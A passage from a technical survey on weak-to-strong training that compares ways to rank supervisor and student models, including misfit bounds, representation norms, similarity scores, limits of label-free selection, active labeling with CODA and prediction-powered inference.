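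Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by adjusting its probabilities until they satisfied particular rules. The forecaster became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. The same could happen to a student whose training rewards consistency when replies swap places, as one method in Wen and colleagues' project did. Ranking students by that swap test would favor this one whether or not it had learned more, so a fairer comparison would use checks that no training method had optimized.

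## Can differences between supervisor and student predict which pairing will do best?

A student can inherit only the mistakes it can represent, so the damage from weak labels depends on both the supervisor and the student. Several measures built for weak-to-strong training use this idea. They mostly rank supervisors for a given student, or students for a given supervisor, and few apply to methods or checkpoints.

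### The misfit theorem

Charikar and colleagues study students that predict numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule. Let $E_w$ be the supervisor's error, meaning the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and let $E_s$ be the student's error. The misfit $M$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The theorem is

$$E_s \le E_w - M$$

so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. It has three conditions:

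- Training minimizes the squared loss on the weak labels, and the student reaches the minimum.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, which means that averaging two of them in any proportion gives another function in the set. This is true when finetuning changes only the last linear layer of a network.
- The target is realizable, meaning that the student could represent the true function exactly.

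The supervisor can be any function at all.

The proof treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its predictions, so the average squared difference between two models is a squared distance. The functions the student can learn form a convex region, and the truth lies inside it. Training moves the student to the supervisor's projection, which is the point of the region closest to the supervisor. From there, a small step toward the truth stays inside the region, so it can't bring the student closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the squares of the two sides that meet there add up to no more than the square of the third side, which gives $E_s + M \le E_w$.

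Suppose two examples have true values (3, 0). The supervisor predicts (1, 2), and the student can only learn functions that give 0 on the second example. The closest the student can get to the supervisor is (1, 0). The supervisor's error is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, the misfit is 2 and the student's error is 2. The student copies the supervisor's mistake on the first example but avoids the mistake on the second because it cannot represent a nonzero value there.

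If the last layer is linear with no restrictions on its weights, the region is flat, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues found that the two were almost exactly equal in simulations. There is no need to subtract new errors, as there was in two-class tasks, because a student that could represent the truth differs from its supervisor only in ways that help on average.

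Realizability is the condition most likely to fail. A student that can only output a constant has a large misfit with any good supervisor, but it is useless. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles in their simulations, using eight-layer networks to supervise two-layer ones, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. The same happened without a reversal when they gave both networks little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse representations than the smaller one. A developer who uses misfit therefore has to know which model has the better representations, and can't tell that from size alone.

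Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for targets that are only nearly realizable. If the student's lowest possible error is $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 divides this term by only 10.

### Choosing a supervisor by error minus misfit

The theorem suggests choosing the student with the smallest $E_w - M$. Charikar and colleagues tested this rule on three datasets of molecular properties. The student was always MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules, and only its last layer changed. The supervisors were eight much smaller transformers, with hidden sizes (the lengths of their internal vectors) from 8 to 96.

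The table gives rank correlations calculated from the published errors, with signs adjusted so that 1 means a perfect ranking. It also includes a simple baseline that ranks the supervisors by hidden size, largest first.

| Dataset | Rho, error minus misfit | Rho, hidden size | Error of the rule's pick | Error with the largest supervisor | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
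| ESOL | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 0.57 | 0.93 | 5.00 | 4.78 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best student on two of the three datasets. On the third, FreeSolv, its pick had an error 1.16 above the lowest, compared with an average of 2.67 above for a random pick. That is useful, but hidden size, which the developer knew before training anything, ranked the students better on two of the three datasets and never picked a worse student than the rule did. With eight students per dataset, the differences could be partly chance, but the rule did not clearly beat hidden size.

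In all 24 cases, the student's true error was higher than $E_w - M$, which should have been an upper bound. For the best student on ESOL, the bound was −0.89, even though a squared error can't be negative. The extra error terms are therefore large on these datasets, and they differ between supervisors, so they can change the ranking.

Calculating $M$ requires only unlabeled examples and the two models' predictions, but calculating $E_w$, the supervisor's error, requires true labels. This removes most of the rule's practical value, since a developer who has those labels can usually use them to measure each student's error too. The rule can still help if someone measured the supervisor's error earlier on the same kind of examples and the labels are no longer available.

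When all the students share one supervisor, $E_w$ is the same for each of them, so the rule ranks them by misfit alone, highest first, without any true labels.

### Misfit in classification

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probabilities for the right answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They observe that the geometric argument works for every Bregman divergence, a family of measures of difference that includes both squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. For two classes, with probabilities $p$ and $q$ for the first class, the KL divergence is

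$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the set of classifiers is convex and contains the truth, the student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisor's by at least $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor})$, averaged over examples. This holds only if training minimized this average divergence. Ordinary training minimizes $D(\text{supervisor}\,\|\,\text{student})$ instead, and the two can differ considerably. If the supervisor gives a class 90% and the student gives it 50%, $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor})$ is 0.51 and $D(\text{supervisor}\,\|\,\text{student})$ is 0.37.

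Convexity is also a problem, because averaging the probabilities of two logistic classifiers usually doesn't give another logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ logistic layers on top of the student's representations. With $c$ classes, this leaves an error term of order $\sqrt{c/k}$. For $k = 100$, the square root is 0.14 with two classes and 3.2 with a thousand, so the guarantee is weak for tasks with many classes.

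In the language experiments, GPT-2 supervised three larger versions of itself on four datasets. On all four, larger students had greater misfit and lower test loss. On two image datasets, where AlexNet supervised two stronger vision models, the student with greater misfit also had lower test loss. Ranking by misfit therefore put the students in the correct order by loss every time, but each comparison included only two or three students, and on the language datasets ranking by size would have given the same order. A more informative test would compare students of similar size from different families.

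The theorem concerns loss and guarantees nothing about accuracy. In these experiments, though, accuracy rose with misfit on both image datasets, and on three of the four language datasets it did not fall as misfit increased.

The measured misfit consistently exceeded the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to students being unable to represent the task exactly, since even students trained on true labels had noticeable test loss. When they measured loss against the best strong model's predictions instead of the truth, misfit and gain matched more closely. A student's own limits add more to the overestimate when the student is less capable, which raises less capable students in a ranking by misfit.

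### Measuring which errors the student can inherit

Xue and colleagues start from the models' representations, the vectors into which a network turns its inputs. They assume that finetuning learns a linear function of these vectors. They also assume that only the principal directions, those in which the vectors vary the most, affect predictions on new examples. Their measure takes four steps:

1. Run the same $n$ unlabeled examples through both models and collect the representations.
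2. Keep only the principal directions of each model, dropping those whose variance is below a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest.
3. For each model, build an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ whose entries are the inner products between the representations of every pair of examples. The more similar the model considers two examples, the larger the entry.
4. Compute $P = \frac{K}{n}\left(\frac{K}{n} + \beta I\right)^{-1}$ for each model, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ stands for the strength of regularization.

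$P$ is a softened projection. It multiplies each direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of $K/n$ in that direction. A direction ten times as strong as $\beta$ keeps 91% of its length, and one a tenth as strong keeps 9%. So $P$ keeps the patterns of labels that a model can learn from its main directions and suppresses the others.

Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be these matrices for the supervisor and the student, and let $y$ be the vector of true labels. The supervisor learns roughly $P_w y$, which leaves an error of $(I-P_w)y$. On new examples, the student can reproduce only the part of this error that lies in its main directions, which is $P_s(I-P_w)y$. Xue and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the average squared size of this part equals the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. This difference is the student's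 shortfall from learning from weak labels instead of true ones.

The formula still contains the true labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues use the norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Up to a small error,

$$\text{shortfall} \le C \times \lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert^2$$

where $C$ is the average squared label. Since $C$ is the same for every supervisor on a dataset, a developer can rank the supervisors by the norm alone, lowest first.

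### How the norm and the misfit fit together

The advice to look for a large misfit and a small norm is consistent because the two measures describe different parts of the supervisor's error. If $P_s$ is an exact projection and the target is realizable, the supervisor's squared error splits into a part the student inherits, $P_s(I-P_w)y$, and a part it doesn't, $(I-P_s)(I-P_w)y$. The norm limits the size of the first part, and the misfit is the size of the second.

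In an example by Xue and colleagues, the supervisor's main direction mixes signal and noise, with 60% of its variance coming from the true label, while the student's main direction contains the label itself. If the labels have a variance of 1, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. The misfit on new examples is 0.24, which exactly equals the student's gain over the supervisor.

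This student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, so its misfit on the training examples is close to zero. It absorbs the noise in those labels through minor directions that have no effect on new inputs. Misfit, like agreement, is therefore informative only on held-out examples.

The squared norm in this example is 0.40, well above the true shortfall of 0.16. This gap doesn't matter much for ranking, because the norm and the shortfall both fall as the share of signal in the supervisor's direction rises. Ranking such supervisors by the norm therefore still gives the correct order.

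The norm can still give the wrong order because it reflects the worst case over all possible labels. Suppose the student has two main directions and the task depends only on the first. Supervisor A covers the first direction completely and misses the second, which gives a norm of 1, although the student loses nothing. Supervisor B covers half of each, which gives a norm of 0.5 and a shortfall of a quarter of $C$, so the norm wrongly ranks B first. More generally, it ranks the supervisors in the same order for every task that uses the same inputs. If one model judges the grammar of a set of essays better and another judges their arguments better, the norm can't rank each first for its own task. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable because unlabeled data alone isn't always enough to tell which supervisor is best.

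Each measure also works only when one of the models stays fixed. Changing the supervisor changes $E_w$, so misfit alone no longer ranks the students. Changing the student changes the ceiling model's error, which the norm leaves out and which can't be measured without true labels. A developer choosing among several supervisors and several students therefore can't rank all the pairings with either measure.

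Both measures also assume that students improve because they know something the supervisor doesn't. In *W2S*, Lei contrasts this with another explanation, that the student uses its knowledge more efficiently during finetuning. If both models can represent a task almost perfectly with their main directions, the predicted shortfall is near zero for every pairing, whatever the norm is. Differences in the norm then come from labels the task doesn't use, and they don't show which student learns most efficiently.

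### Tests with 200 supervisors

Xue and colleagues checked the norm in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors.

| Datasets | Student | Supervisors | Part of the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Last layer |
| Two on moral judgments | NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Last layer |
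| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

Xue and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between the norm and the student's test error on all eight datasets. Their language-model experiment is the closest to ordinary weak-to-strong training, since it follows the procedure of Burns and colleagues, but it also departs furthest from the theory, because finetuning the whole model changes the representations. Xue and colleagues used the pretrained models' internal activations in place of those representations, so a developer could calculate the norm before finetuning any of the 28 supervisors. That would save a lot of compute if the ranking were reliable.

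Model size does not explain the results. Among the smaller language models, size correlated poorly with the student's error, while the norm still correlated strongly. In the molecular experiment, some supervisors with a hidden size of 64 produced better students than some with a hidden size of 128, probably because they had been pretrained for longer, and the norm reflected this difference. A harder test would compare the norm with each supervisor's own accuracy, since more accurate supervisors should tend to have a lower norm.

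The 150 molecular supervisors provide less evidence than 150 distinct models would. They come in three sizes, each pretrained for 1 to 50 epochs, so many of them are nearly the same model. The language models are more varied, though seven of the 28 belong to one family, LaMini.

The correlations also depend on the values Xue and colleagues chose for the settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The supervisors share one pair of values and the student has its own. They fixed these values for all datasets in the first two experiments, but the appendix gives no reason for them. The supervisors' $\beta$ ranges from 0.1 for the molecules to 0.0001 for the moral judgments, so a developer with a new task would not know which value to use.

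For the language models, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the one with the highest correlation. The norm can be computed without labels, but picking the best combination requires the students' true test errors. The worst combination still gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets, which would put roughly 70% of pairs in the right order.

A correlation of 0.6 is the better guide to what a developer could expect without labels. That is good for a score that uses neither true labels nor finetuning, and with 28 supervisors it is very unlikely to be chance. But these supervisors ranged from about 60 million to 774 million parameters, so a developer choosing among a few similar candidates should expect a lower correlation.

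### Similarity before training

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar the supervisor's and student's answers are, instead of their representations, before weak-to-strong training. It then tests whether less similar pairs gain more. The experiments paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion), and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

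Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the similarity score corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement that two independent models of the same quality would reach. For questions with two options, it is $a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A score of 0 means the models share no more mistakes than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

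Computing the score requires true labels because $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the correct option. Observed agreement can be measured without labels, but it doesn't determine the score by itself. Suppose the models in each of two pairs agree on 82% of questions, and all the models are fully confident. If the models in the first pair are each 90% accurate, their expected agreement is 82% and $\kappa$ is 0. If the models in the second pair are each 60% accurate, their expected agreement is 52% and $\kappa$ is 0.63, which means they share many more mistakes than chance would predict.

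Across the 180 combinations of pair and task, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this arises because a student that starts far below its supervisor can gain a lot just by catching up, and also tends to be less similar to it. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation fell to −0.35. That was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain, compared with 72% of the total variation before. They controlled for the gap rather than for the supervisor's accuracy alone, so these figures don't show exactly how much similarity would improve a prediction based on supervisor accuracy.

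Gain in this study is the increase over the student's starting accuracy, so ranking by gain, like ranking by PGR, can put a less accurate student first. The correlation also pools 15 tasks, so part of it may reflect which tasks leave room for improvement, and it doesn't show how well similarity would order the 12 pairs on a single task.

In the study, the students' accuracy rose on average from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for supervisors and 86.3% for ceiling models. The trained students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling model had got right, and 42.2% of those that only the supervisor had got right. Goel and colleagues conclude that students also learn things from their supervisors that training on true labels would not have brought out. A student that combined the correct answers of the supervisor and the ceiling model would reach 89.2%. The measure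 by Xue and colleagues treats any difference from the ceiling model as a loss, so it gives a supervisor no credit for correctly answering questions that the ceiling model gets wrong.

### Methods, hyperparameters and checkpoints

None of these papers compares several label-free estimators across a grid of methods, hyperparameters and checkpoints. Charikar et al. and Xue et al. ranked supervisors, Mulgund and Pabbaraju compared students of different sizes, and Goel et al. related supervisor-student similarity to gain across pairs and tasks. A direct test would train one pairing in many ways and compare how well misfit, weak-label agreement, confidence and the nuclear norm rank the resulting students.

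There is little reason to expect the pairing measures to do well in such an audit. The norm, as Xue and colleagues calculate it, depends only on the pretrained models and fixed settings, and the similarity score depends only on the models before weak-to-strong training. Both therefore give the same score to every method and checkpoint within a pairing.

Misfit changes during training, but the theorem covers only a student that has reached the minimum of its loss. In the example with two predictions, the truth was (3, 0), the supervisor predicted (1, 2), and the fully trained student predicted (1, 0), with a misfit of 2 and an error of 2. An earlier checkpoint at either (2, 0) or (0, 0) would have a misfit of 2.5, but the error would be 0.5 at (2, 0) and 4.5 at (0, 0). Ranking by misfit would tie these two checkpoints and place both above the fully trained student, although the first is much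 more accurate than that student and the second is much less accurate.

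## When can unlabeled data not settle the order, and how many true labels would?

In the last example, the checkpoints at (2, 0) and (0, 0) had errors of 0.5 and 4.5. If the true values had been (−1, 0) instead of (3, 0), the errors would have been swapped, but the supervisor and both checkpoints would have made the same predictions. A score that uses only predictions gives the same ranking in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Li and Cai work out what extra knowledge would settle the order, and how many true labels a developer needs without it.

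### The part of the gap that depends on the truth

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the predictions of two students, $f$ the true values, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the students' average squared errors. Expanding the squares gives

$$R_1 - R_2 = \mathbb{E}[s_1^2] - \mathbb{E}[s_2^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(s_1 - s_2)]$$

A developer can compute the first two terms from unlabeled examples. The last term requires true labels because it is the average product of the true label and the difference between the students' predictions.

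Li and Cai construct two worlds that differ only in that last term. Each example has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 predicts $2u+z+v$, and supervisor 2 predicts $-2u+z-v$. The student model can't use $v$, so it learns $2u+z$ from supervisor 1 and $-2u+z$ from supervisor 2. The truth is $u/2+v$ in world A and $-u/2-v$ in world B.

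| Average squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Average of the two students | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Both students' predictions have an average square of 5, so the observable part of the gap is zero. The students differ by $4u$, whose average product with the truth is 2 in world A and −2 in world B, so the gap is −4 in world A and +4 in world B. The inputs, the supervisors and any students trained from them are identical in the two worlds, so unlimited unlabeled data would not help. A rule that has to pick one student, even at random, has an expected regret of at least 2 in squared error in one of the worlds.

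A developer who may combine the students can beat both of them in both worlds by taking their plain average. The best mixture gives the better student a weight of 5/8 and has an error of 2.00. Li and Cai prove that without labels, any rule for choosing the weights has an expected regret of at least 0.25 in one of the worlds, and equal weights achieve this bound.

Someone who knew which supervisor was more accurate could pick the better student here, but Li and Cai give a second example where knowing the supervisors' accuracy doesn't help. Both supervisors have an error of 5 in both worlds, and each is the best possible fit to the truth from the one feature it can see. One student has an error of 4.83 and the other 7.50, but which is which depends on the world, so a developer who knows these facts about the supervisors still can't tell which student is better.

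### How far this applies to finetuned language models

The results on mixtures and label counts assume squared loss and a single linear learning rule for all supervisors. The learning rate, stopping time and regularization must not depend on the labels. Training only the last layer of a fixed network can satisfy these conditions. Finetuning a whole language model violates them, as does tuning the hyperparameters separately for each supervisor. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic.

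The problem is more general because the identity holds for any two students, however they were trained. Classification has the same problem. In a two-class task, exactly one of two students is right wherever they disagree, so swapping the true labels on those examples would reverse their order without changing any prediction.

But these are worst cases, and the true labels on real tasks are not arbitrary. Label-free scores have ranked some sets of models well because capable models are usually right more often than not and their mistakes are partly independent. A developer who relies on such a score is assuming that something similar holds for their own models, and more unlabeled data can't confirm that assumption.

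It is unclear how often the problem matters in practice. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave the comparison with real supervisors to future work.

### Extra knowledge that settles the order

Unlabeled data can sometimes settle the order if we know a limit $\rho$ on the root-mean-square distance between the truth and some reference predictions, such as the supervisor's. The student closer to the reference is certain to be better if the two students' squared distances from it differ by more than $2\rho$ times the distance between the students. This requires the students' distances from the reference to average more than $\rho$. When the supervisor is the reference, the condition can therefore never order two students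 that both imitate it to within $\rho$.

Knowing exactly how the supervisors learned from the truth can also help. If each supervisor is the best linear fit from known features, its predictions reveal the part of the truth that those features can express. The part that no supervisor could represent, their common blind spot, stays hidden. Li and Cai define a student's leakage as the part of its predictions that falls in this blind spot. They prove that, when nothing else limits the hidden part, unlabeled data settle the order of all mixtures exactly when every student has the same leakage. In their second example, the blind spot is a feature that raises one student's predictions and lowers the other's, so the order remains open. Weak-to-strong training is prone to this problem because a strong student should be able to use features that its supervisors can't.

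With three or more supervisors, a statistical assumption can replace exact knowledge of their training. Suppose each supervisor's predictions are a multiple of the truth plus an error that is uncorrelated with the predictions of the *other supervisors' students*. If the truth is also correlated with every student's predictions, unlabeled data determine everything the ranking needs except one number, which a developer can estimate from a few true labels. The more familiar assumption, that the supervisors' errors are unrelated to one another and to the truth, is not enough. A student keeps some parts of an error and drops others, and the parts it keeps may be correlated even if the full errors are not. A developer can't verify either the training rule or the statistical assumption from unlabeled data.

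### Why the label count doesn't depend on model size

By the identity, true labels are needed only to estimate how the truth relates to the differences between students. Two students have one difference, and the students of $m$ supervisors have at most $m-1$ independent ones. Extra knowledge may resolve some of these directions, wholly or partly. Li and Cai measure what remains by the unresolved trace $d$, which is at most $m-1$. If a developer uses $n$ random true labels to choose the best mixture, then

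$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{v^2 d}{n}$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. Li and Cai also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so ten students with a hundred billion parameters each need no more labels than ten small ones with the same $v^2$ and $d$. In the two-world example, $d$ is 1 and $v^2$ is 2.25, so ten labels already guarantee an expected regret below 0.23. In simulations, regret roughly doubled each time the unresolved trace doubled, from 2 to 4 to 8.

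The same analysis shows when a developer has enough labels to choose among students but too few to train on. Training on $n$ true labels alone gives an expected error of at least about $\sigma^2 d_{\text{eff}}/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent patterns the student has to learn. Suppose the effective dimension is 1,000, the noise variance is 1, there are ten supervisors, and the best mixture of their students has an error 0.5 above the lowest possible for this kind of student. Using the labels to choose a mixture then beats training on them until there are about 2,000 labels. The formula assumes normally distributed inputs. A developer can't calculate this limit in advance because the 0.5 can't be observed.

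A random sample of examples to label can also miss the ones on which two students differ. If they differ on only 1% of examples, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of those.

### Labeling the examples that separate the candidates

Without any labels, a developer can find the examples on which students disagree, then collect true labels only for those. Suppose two students on a two-class task disagree on 10% of examples and differ by two points in accuracy. The better student is then right on 60% of the disagreements. About 40 true labels on randomly chosen disagreements are enough to rank the two correctly 90% of the time. Matching that with examples chosen at random from the whole set takes about 410 labels.

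*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* extends this idea to many candidates with a method called CODA:

1. Add up the candidates' probabilities on each example to get a consensus answer.
2. Compare each candidate with the consensus to form an initial belief about how often it confuses each class with another.
3. Calculate each candidate's probability of being the best one.
4. Find the example whose true label would, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best, and ask a person to label it.
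5. Update the beliefs and return to step 3.

The tests covered 26 tasks and more than 3,500 models. CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on over 80% of them. The paper reports that CODA needed over 70% fewer labels than the previous best method.

The table compares CODA's initial beliefs, which use no true labels, with small labeled sets. It gives average selection regret in accuracy points, calculated from the paper's published results for each task.

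| Tasks | Candidates per task | No labels | 50 random | 100 random | 50 chosen by CODA | 100 chosen by CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 DomainNet object tasks | 200 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 WILDS tasks | 20–240 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 other image tasks | 30–80 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 language tasks | 82–109 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| All 26 | | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

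The DomainNet candidates most resemble a weak-to-strong grid, because they are 20 checkpoints from each of ten training algorithms. On the DomainNet tasks, the consensus alone did slightly better on average than 100 random labels. On the other 14 tasks, it beat 100 random labels only twice, and its regret reached 14.8 points on a language task and 11.3 on tumor slides. With 100 random labels, the average regret on the worst task was 3.3 points. A small labeled set is therefore most useful for avoiding a very bad choice. Students of one supervisor would probably need it more, since the consensus would include their inherited errors.

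CODA's average with 100 labels is poor because of a single failure on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Its regret there rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels to 56 points after 100, because it overestimated how balanced the classes were and switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer. Twenty extra labels on randomly chosen sentences would almost certainly have exposed a gap that large. CODA's existing labels can't replace this check because CODA chose those examples to be informative, not to represent the whole test set.

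### A few true labels with many automatic ones

A developer can also keep the weak supervisor's labels and use a few true ones to correct them. This approach, called prediction-powered inference, estimates a student's error rate as

$$\underbrace{\rho \times \text{automatic error}}_{\text{many unlabeled examples}} + \underbrace{(\text{true error} - \rho \times \text{automatic error})}_{\text{few labeled examples}}$$

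Automatic error is the student's error rate when the automatic labels count as correct, and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The two automatic-error terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the automatic labels are. Good automatic labels reduce the estimate's random error.

For ranking students, the number of true labels that the supervisor's labels can save depends on the supervisor's accuracy $q$ on the examples where the students disagree. With two classes, plenty of unlabeled examples and a small accuracy gap between the students, giving the supervisor's labels full weight multiplies the number of random true labels needed by $4(1-q)$, which reduces it only if $q$ is above 75%. The best weight is about $2q-1$, which multiplies the number by $1-(2q-1)^2$. The ranking then needs 36% as many true labels at $q = 0.9$, but 84% at 0.7 and 96% at 0.6. Students tend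 to disagree on hard examples, so $q$ is probably lower than the supervisor's overall accuracy, and a weak supervisor may save very few true labels.

In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) remove the need to know the best weight. Their method tries many weights at once and shifts toward those that build up evidence fastest as true labels arrive. In a simulation with automatic labels that were right 99%, 90% and 70% of the time, the weight settled near 0.9, 0.5 and 0. They prove that, if the tolerated chance of error is small enough, the method needs no more true labels on average than one that ignores the automatic labels.

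They also used it to choose the smallest compressed version of a language model that lost no more than 10% in performance on trivia questions. The new method's choices stayed within this limit, while choices based only on a larger model's judgments, or on a simple average over the true labels, exceeded it.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applied this approach to 20 configurations of a wireless traffic scheduler. Sixteen met the requirement that at most 30% of test episodes have long delays. With 80 true labels, combining true and automatic labels at full weight certified 94% of those 16, compared with 59% for true labels alone. The combined method certified nearly all of them with 400 true labels, while true labels alone certified fewer than 80% even with 2,000. These results are close to a best case because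 Farzaneh and Simeone simulated the automatic evaluator from the true outcomes and made it match them closely.

Such a certificate shows that a configuration meets a fixed standard, but doesn't rank the ones that pass. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines human preferences with a language model's judgments to find the range of ranks each model could have, and the judgments can narrow these ranges. The paper also proves that reliable ranking needs continued human sampling, because even an accurate judge can't reproduce every human preference.

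### A small labeled set or a label-free score?

For two students that disagree on 10% of examples in a two-class task, the table compares a label-free score, which has a specific error of two points, with true labels for randomly chosen examples. The first three results columns give the chance of putting the students in the right order. The last two give the number of labels needed for a 90% chance.

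| True gap | Label-free score | 50 random labels | 500 random labels | Random labels for 90% | Labels on disagreements for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 96% | 87% | over 99% | 65 | 5 |
| 2 points | 76% | 67% | 92% | 410 | 40 |
| 1 point | 64% | 59% | 76% | 1,640 | 160 |
| 0.5 points | 57% | 54% | 64% | 6,570 | 660 |

Under these assumptions, the score orders two students about as well as 125 random labels would, whatever the gap between them. Random labels therefore beat the score only when there are more than about 125 of them, and the gap determines whether either is good enough. At five points, the score is reliable and labels add little. Between one and five points, a developer who needs the right order would need to label a few hundred to about 1,600 random examples, or about a tenth as many examples on which the students disagree. Below one point, neither the score nor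 a small random set is much better than guessing, so it makes sense to treat the students as tied unless the difference is important enough to justify labeling hundreds of disagreements.

The figure of 125 labels is proportional to how often the students disagree, so it would be 25 for students that disagree on 2% of examples. It is also inversely proportional to the square of the specific error, so a score with a four-point error is worth only about 30 labels. Nobody can measure that error on a new task without true labels.

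Even a few true labels can rank students much better than a score whose bias depends on how each student was trained. For example, weak-label agreement ranked student S above student R, though R is 12 points more accurate. If the two disagree on 21.5% of examples, as calculated earlier, true labels for 50 random examples would rank R first about 96% of the time.

A small random set of true labels is less reliable for ranking many candidates. With 100 labels, accuracy is always a whole percentage, so students with similar accuracies often tie. This is probably one reason why 100 true labels ranked the eight weakly supervised networks no better than a label model did. In a large grid, the highest score on so few labels also partly reflects luck. Labeling examples on which the candidates disagree reduces both problems, because every label separates at least two candidates.
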